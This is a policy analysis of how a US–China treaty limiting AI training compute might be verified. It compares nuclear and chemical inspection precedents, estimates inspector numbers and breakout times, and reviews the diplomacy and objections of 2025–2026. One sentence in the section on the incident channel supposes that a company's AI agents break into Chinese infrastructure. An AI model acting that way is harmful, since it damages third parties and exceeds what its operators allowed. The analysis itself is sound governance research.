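Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons keep accounts of their nuclear material and report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and leave seals and cameras behind so that they do not have to measure everything again. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. In the early 2020s the agency's safeguards department had more than 800 staff and contractors and a regular budget of about €150 million a year. Its inspectors made roughly 3,000 visits a year and spent about 14,000 days in the field.

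The IAEA also states what it is trying to detect and how quickly. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is ready for use, or within three months if it is still in spent fuel. An AI treaty could set similar goals, but the detection times could be much shorter. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 5,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under six days. They would take about 19 months to reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, so quarterly visits might be enough.

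The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry whose work is mostly lawful, as an AI treaty would. Its inspectorate has about 500 staff and, before the pandemic, visited roughly 240 commercial chemical sites a year out of several thousand it could inspect. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.

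The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules work in a real dispute.

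Several features of AI chips weaken these precedents:

- **Numbers.** Scher and colleagues count over 700 nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring. The world had 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If these were all H100s and operators replaced 0.45% a year, inspectors would have to supervise the scrapping of about 200 chips a day, before counting working chips that owners retire.
- **Commercial value.** A seal can stay on a container of spent fuel for years. Technicians need to open AI servers often, and each hour of delay costs the owner money. Seals are more practical for stored chips and for the inspectors' own equipment.
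- **Replacement.** Owners replace chips within a few years, so the register changes constantly, and inspectors must learn to check each new design.
- **Lawful use.** A chip that someone used for illegal training looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but an operator can delete a model in minutes.

Managed access has a similar difficulty, because the convention explicitly allows hosts to cover computers and log them off. This protects a chemical company's secrets but would hide what an AI inspector had come to check. A challenge inspection would be much better at finding undeclared chips than at showing what they had been used for.

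### Who inspects, and how many people it takes

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles directly, while the IAEA inspects on behalf of its members. The draft combines these approaches. Its technical body coordinates inspections and keeps the register, but the United States and China also run their own verification and receive everything the body collects. Other countries would have to trust one of the two or rely on the technical body. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, could not easily join as a state, but Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an agreement that includes the United States.

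The number of inspectors depends mainly on how many sites there are and how often someone must visit. Suppose states have moved their chips into 1,000 declared sites, and make these further assumptions:

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Visits to each site | 4 a year |
| Work per visit | 3 inspectors for 4 days, or 12 inspector-days |
| Days each inspector spends at sites | 100 a year; the rest goes on travel, reports, training and leave |
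| Support staff, such as analysts and technicians | 2 per inspector |
| Cost per employee, including travel and offices | $200,000 a year |

The inspectorate would need:

1,000 × 4 × 12 = 48,000 inspector-days a year

48,000 ÷ 100 = 480 inspectors, or 1,440 staff with support

1,440 × $200,000 = $288 million a year

This is more than three times as much fieldwork as the IAEA does. On each visit, a team could check 300 randomly chosen chips at 25 per inspector per day, enough for a 95% chance of detecting that 1% were missing. The cost, which excludes cameras, taps and other equipment, is less than 0.1% of the roughly $380 billion that 10 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. If states left their chips in 10,000 sites, the same schedule would need 4,800 inspectors, which is a practical reason for moving chips into fewer sites.

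The draft calls for continuous checks, so quarterly visits would not be enough. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at a site around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, takes 2,190 shifts a year. If each inspector works 220 shifts a year, each site needs about 10 inspectors. The 100 largest sites would need 1,000 inspectors and all 1,000 sites would need 10,000, twice the number of technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for the top AI companies. Most of these inspectors would guard equipment and check cables, so they would not need to be AI researchers, but each government would have to vet them as possible spies. Smaller sites would have to rely mostly on cameras and sensors, which inspectors would visit to check.

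### Military and intelligence data centres

The draft treaty allows different methods for sensitive sites, with more automation, tighter security and less access for foreigners. It leaves the details to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair. The main options differ in how much they leave unverified.

| Option | What inspectors learn | What remains unverified |
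|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | The number of chips and everything they compute |
| Declared total only | How many chips the government says it has | Whether the total is true, and all use |
| Checks at the fence | Power supply, and large equipment going in and out | What the chips compute |
| Managed access | How many chips there are and how they are connected | What the chips do between visits |
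| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a model together | Training within a group, and all use of finished models |
| Automated checks in a guarded room | Whether samples of the work followed the rules | Work that bypasses the equipment, much of which does not exist yet |

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for declaring only a total. A state without nuclear weapons may take material out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine, provided it promises not to use the material in weapons and tells the IAEA the total quantity. A similar exemption for chips would be safe only if the total were small. At 40% of its 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year, so 80 exempt chips could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in a year. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup>, a government could exempt nearly 8,000 chips before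 they could reach it in a year.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also offers a precedent for checks at a site's perimeter. Inspectors kept a presence outside certain missile plants for up to 13 years and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A chip is far easier than a missile to hide in a vehicle, so this method would work better for whole racks than for single chips.

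Scher and Thiergart consider slow links especially promising because inspectors would not need access to code. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only enough outside bandwidth to send text. This would interfere with a very large training run, but 128 H100s could still perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations by themselves in about seven and a half months. Slow links therefore suit a treaty with a limit above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They also do not stop the military from using an existing model to plan attacks or write malicious software.

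Governments could reduce the problem by keeping large AI clusters away from other secret work, which Harack and colleagues list as good practice. Inspectors could then visit the cluster without passing through a command centre or weapons laboratory. But a separate building does not help if the computation itself is secret. Until automated checks work, the other side would have to accept the uncertainty or insist that the military switch the chips off.

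### Disputed findings and breaches

Since many discrepancies will be innocent, the treaty needs a way to settle ambiguous findings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for an explanation and further investigation, then escalating to more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties. If 1% of the 4,000 visits in the staffing example produced a false alarm, there would be 40 cases a year to resolve.

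Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A state that used all its allotted time could keep inspectors out for six days, plus however long the Council took to decide. In that time 5,000 H100s could exceed the training limit, so inspectors would need the power to pause a suspicious cluster during the dispute. The draft gives the technical body that power over declared training runs, but this would not help with undiscovered clusters.

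A more serious flaw is that the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so its founding members, the United States and China, could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Adopting that rule would make evasion harder, but it would need a larger council, because with only two members neither could outvote the other.

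For a confirmed breach, the draft lets the Executive Council demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence could sabotage a project through a cyberattack or destroy the chips by military force without waiting for the Council, which would review the action. Knowing this, a state might hesitate to give a rival the exact location of every large cluster. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but they could hide some of their missiles at sea. States whose AI chips had been moved into a few declared sites under a treaty would have no similar hidden reserve.

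Heavier penalties require stronger evidence. A power reading that looks like training could justify a visit or a one-day pause, but it would be weak grounds for an airstrike. Investigators would also need to establish whether the government, the data centre or a customer was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes making cloud companies and host governments report violations promptly, so that a failure to report would count against them. This is reasonable for a large training run at a declared site, but a government may not know about a few hundred smuggled chips in a warehouse.

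## Why governments may refuse or leave an agreement

By the end of their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI but had not agreed to check each other's chips or data centres. Even with better equipment, both would still have reasons to refuse such checks, as would the smaller countries that host data centres for foreign customers.

### China's objections

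On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia denied the allegation. The regulator had pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. According to TRT World, it wanted to know whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems.

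The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and a signed reply to a ping does not give anyone access to a chip's data. But Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips. Despite any denial from Nvidia, a Chinese operator that installs the updates still has to trust the company, and the American government that has legal power over it, not to add hidden functions.

China has responded mainly by relying less on American chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A year later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he linked the low orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, which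 he thinks are probably many years behind. As China uses more of its own chips, it loses less by rejecting American conditions.

In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected on similar grounds to BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

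In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described in more detail what Beijing might accept. It suggested that China and the United States should agree on which AI incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. These duties would go further than an exchange of views, but each government would still be reporting on itself, and Yuyuan Tantian does not set official policy.

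### American reluctance

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to a global regulator but would accept a deal between two leaders. However, the most reliable ways to check compliance with such a deal would bring Chinese officials or equipment into American data centres.

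The United States would have to open more computing power to inspection than China would. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's sample of large AI systems, and China had 15%. If inspectors visited sites in proportion to computing power, they would make five visits in the United States for every one in China. The American sites also hold the leading companies' models and customer data.

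Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, the United States would lose more from an equal limit on training, since it is ahead. Those who mainly fear losing control of AI draw the opposite conclusion. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party will soon control Congress, but she does not speak for all of it, and Trump has two more years in office.

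For now the administration relies on companies to check themselves. Six of them, including Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and that a committee of its board must review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors may find real problems, but China would have little reason to trust auditors chosen by the companies they examine.

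### Countries that host data centres

On 15 November, Singapore, the United States and eight other countries declared that they would protect AI supply chains together. Although Singapore had agreed to cooperate, BIS announced the next day that suppliers would need a licence to send advanced chips there.

Trump has since given host countries another reason to doubt that they would gain from cooperating. On 20 November he said "we're not going to allow" American companies to build data centres abroad. If he followed through, a country such as Malaysia could lose investment no matter how well it tracked chips.

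Countries that host data centres depend on both China and the United States. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, while American companies design the best chips in its data centres. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. A host could lose Chinese customers if it requires American tracking, or lose access to new chips if it refuses.

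Host governments may also object on grounds of sovereignty, because one data centre may hold their own records alongside the work of customers from a dozen countries. A treaty between the United States and China could at least replace changing American demands with common rules. But if those two countries wrote it alone, the hosts would have little say in who entered their data centres.

### How export controls make a treaty harder

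As long as the United States uses pings to enforce export controls, owners of restricted chips in China have good reason to block the pings, and the Chinese government has little reason to object. If a restricted chip in Shanghai responds to a ping, the response is evidence that someone smuggled the chip into China, and investigators can use its serial number to look for the seller. Under a treaty, the same response would be evidence that China had declared the chip honestly.

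By the time China signed a treaty, its engineers would have had years of practice in disconnecting, disguising or replacing tracked chips. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, which would give American prosecutors leads. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

On the American side, the same people are responsible for both the AI dialogue and the chip restrictions. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's department also helped to draft the November chip restrictions. He Lifeng could reasonably ask what would stop the Americans from using information from the dialogue to enforce the restrictions.

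Countries can verify a treaty while export controls are in place. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union while the United States negotiated and verified arms treaties with it. But those inspectors counted Soviet missiles, whereas inspectors under an AI treaty would count chips that are themselves subject to export controls. An AI treaty would therefore need a stricter separation between inspection and export enforcement, such as a ban on using inspection data in export cases.

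China could also reveal fewer serial numbers. It could give inspectors a hash of each number combined with a secret random value, which would prevent them from hashing every possible serial number and looking for matches. Inspectors would choose 300 hashes, and China would reveal only the serial numbers behind them and show the chips. If a third of the stock were smuggled, China would reveal the numbers of about 100 smuggled chips, rather than the several hundred thousand on the full list. But the United States could no longer compare the full list with Nvidia's sales records, which is one of the best ways to find undeclared chips.

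### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

The two governments could build monitoring devices together and take some apart at random. Suppose one side has tampered with two devices out of 20, and the other dismantles five. The chance that it picks at least one of the altered devices is:

1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 45%

Dismantling ten would raise the chance to 76%. This helps only if experts can recognise the tampering, and Cankaya doubts they could in complex chips. Joint work on advanced chips would also give China skills that the United States is trying to keep from it, so the two countries could realistically build only simple devices together.

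Open designs would let both sides look for hidden functions before anyone installed the equipment, but they would not prove that a factory had built the published design. Opening only some parts would also leave doubts. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program is open-source, but the chip's firmware is not public, so a Chinese regulator could read the program's code and still not know whether the chip had a backdoor.

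A neutral operator could run the landmark servers and keep the register, so neither government would have to rely on the other's agency. But it would need a host country, equipment and the chip makers' cooperation, and the United States could threaten to cut off the operator's access to American technology. Potential host countries are also taking sides. Singapore, for example, has close ties to both powers but has signed the American-led declaration. Even if the operator reported a violation accurately, it might have no way to make a government respond.

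Giving every country the same duties would remove the grievance that some face checks others do not. The Chip Security Act, for example, would impose checks on foreign buyers but not on American ones. Equal duties would still affect countries differently, because the United States would expose more sites, while countries with few chips would accept a limit on how far they could catch up. Those countries would probably want access to the leaders' AI systems in return, and would then depend on the leaders to keep providing it.

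### What diplomacy had produced by December 2026

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of those talks. Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments say its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

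The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing mistook it for a deliberate attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that the two governments had not publicly defined what counts as an incident or named who would answer a call. The government receiving a warning would also have no right to inspect anything, so it would have to rely on the other's word or its own intelligence.

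The US-China dialogue on AI may depend on trade relations. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so a new dispute over chips or rare earths could also interrupt the safety talks.

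Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would not help monitor it, because the rule concerns how commanders use a model's output. UDN reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, under terms that still covered only an exchange of views and work on the incident channel.

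Pax Silica is a separate, American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as an effort to build a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. In the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, participants say they intend to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and recognise the importance of enforcing their own technology controls together. By June 2026 the group had 21 members, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). These members make much of the equipment and memory that advanced chips need, so their records could help build a register.

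Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Business Today says it commits them to strengthen safeguards against theft and illicit transfer. The wording in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) is weaker, with signatories affirming that protecting sensitive technology is a "shared endeavor" and resolving to set up working groups, but accepting no duty to track chips or admit inspectors. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five proposed groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and one on AI security, either of which could later take up chip tracking. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. China would therefore distrust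 a register that grew out of Pax Silica from the start.

Some of the pressure for verification has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked in a letter for tools to pace AI development, which would have to include a way to check that competitors were also slowing down. However, the letter cannot commit their employers or governments to anything.

| Step | What the participants agreed or asked for | Does it commit anyone to verification? |
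|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | Exchange views and set up an incident channel | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Keep humans involved in major decisions, according to Bessent | No |
| "Joint guardrails" | Agree on rules that neither side has described | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Cooperate on supply chains | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Protect sensitive technology and set up working groups | No |
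| White House accord with companies | Hire auditors and set up internal controls | Only to voluntary audits that each company arranges |
| Employees' letter, July | Develop tools to pace AI | No |

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. A Chinese breakthrough might end that confidence, but it could also give Washington a stronger interest in limits.

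### Objections to the monitoring itself

A government that can see who rents chips and what they run could use that knowledge against journalists, political opponents or foreign competitors. The high thresholds that supporters of monitoring cite as protection for ordinary users would exempt people who own a few chips. But most small customers rent theirs in large data centres, where inspectors would check the whole cluster. A customer who uses eight H100s for lawful research could therefore face the same checks as a company training a frontier model.

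Equipment that reports only whether a data centre complies is a better safeguard than a threshold, but it is not ready. It also protects privacy less well when a treaty regulates how computing power is used, because a program must then read the text that customers send. In countries with independent courts, it would help to limit how long officials keep the data and to require a court's approval before they identify a customer. Foreign inspectors could not check what the host country's security services did with the records.

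Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warned in Tech Policy Press that a tracking system would attract hackers and could broadcast the locations of sensitive sites. This adds little risk for the biggest data centres, because Epoch AI already publishes their locations. The risk is greater for a small military cluster that satellite analysts have not noticed, unless its chips report only that they are inside an approved area.

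Hoefer also argues that honest companies would bear the costs while smugglers kept using shell companies and resellers. He proposes that the government instead vet customers and supervise resellers more closely. These measures could help show who uses a chip. But the Super Micro defendants allegedly got past paper checks by naming a false end user, so better vetting would work best alongside a test that the chips had arrived.

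Monitoring could also concentrate power in the few governments and companies that run it. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". Other countries could see a chip register held in Washington as a way to do that. Supporters can answer that control over AI is already concentrated, since five companies hold most of the computing power, and that an unrestrained race might concentrate it further. But a treaty that let two governments veto everyone's training runs would give them a legal right to an advantage they might otherwise lose. Separating the power to inspect from the power to switch chips off would reduce this danger but not remove it.

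Customers may prefer chips that nobody tracks. Trump made a similar point about export bans, saying that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Few buyers could switch soon, because Chinese production is small and much of it will go to Chinese customers, but the risk of losing customers grows as that production does. The risk arises mainly when one country tracks chips alone, because a treaty that covered every major chip maker would leave only secret or illegal suppliers of untracked chips.

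### How a withdrawal might unfold

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Successful inspections were not enough to keep a government in an agreement it disliked. A government can also leave an agreement without announcing it, by delaying inspectors' visas, disputing results or claiming that cameras have broken. Iran reduced its cooperation in steps after the United States left. It exceeded the deal's limits from 2019, ended the additional inspections in 2021, and began removing 27 of the IAEA's cameras in 2022.

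North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and declared the following month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It tested its first nuclear weapon almost four years later. A state with AI chips would not need that long to complete a training run. The table shows how long it would take if all its H100s ran at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

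| H100s available | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because engineers need to prepare the data and software and get that many chips working together. But a government could make most of those preparations before it expelled inspectors. Inspectors would probably notice an abrupt withdrawal within hours, because cameras would fail and ping replies would stop, but they would have much less warning of the decision to withdraw.

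The register would also start to go out of date. Ten thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh roughly 160 tonnes, or about eight lorry-loads. A state could move them within days, and the other side would have to look for them with satellites and informants.

The warning's usefulness depends on how fast the other side can respond. Suppose that, under a treaty, one country has switched off 5 million H100s and another has switched off 1 million. If the country with fewer chips restarts first and the other needs 15 days to notice and follow, the country with more chips would overtake it in total operations less than four days after restarting. If the country with more chips restarts first, the other never catches up while both keep running. A country with fewer chips therefore has more to fear from the other's withdrawal, which gives China a reason to insist on long notice or to keep some chips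 hidden.

China might also doubt that an American promise would last. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a political agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's order on reporting large training runs. Presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties, as Trump did in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

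Negotiators could slow a withdrawal by making chips harder to restart. If inspectors sealed the racks but left the network cables in place, an operator could break the seals and switch the chips on within hours or days. Removing the servers would add weeks rather than months, judging by Nvidia's account of xAI's Colossus, where training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Storing essential parts such as network switches in a third country would add shipping time, and that country could refuse to return them. Governments might accept this for chips that the treaty keeps switched off, but they are unlikely to accept it for chips that their companies and armed forces use every day.
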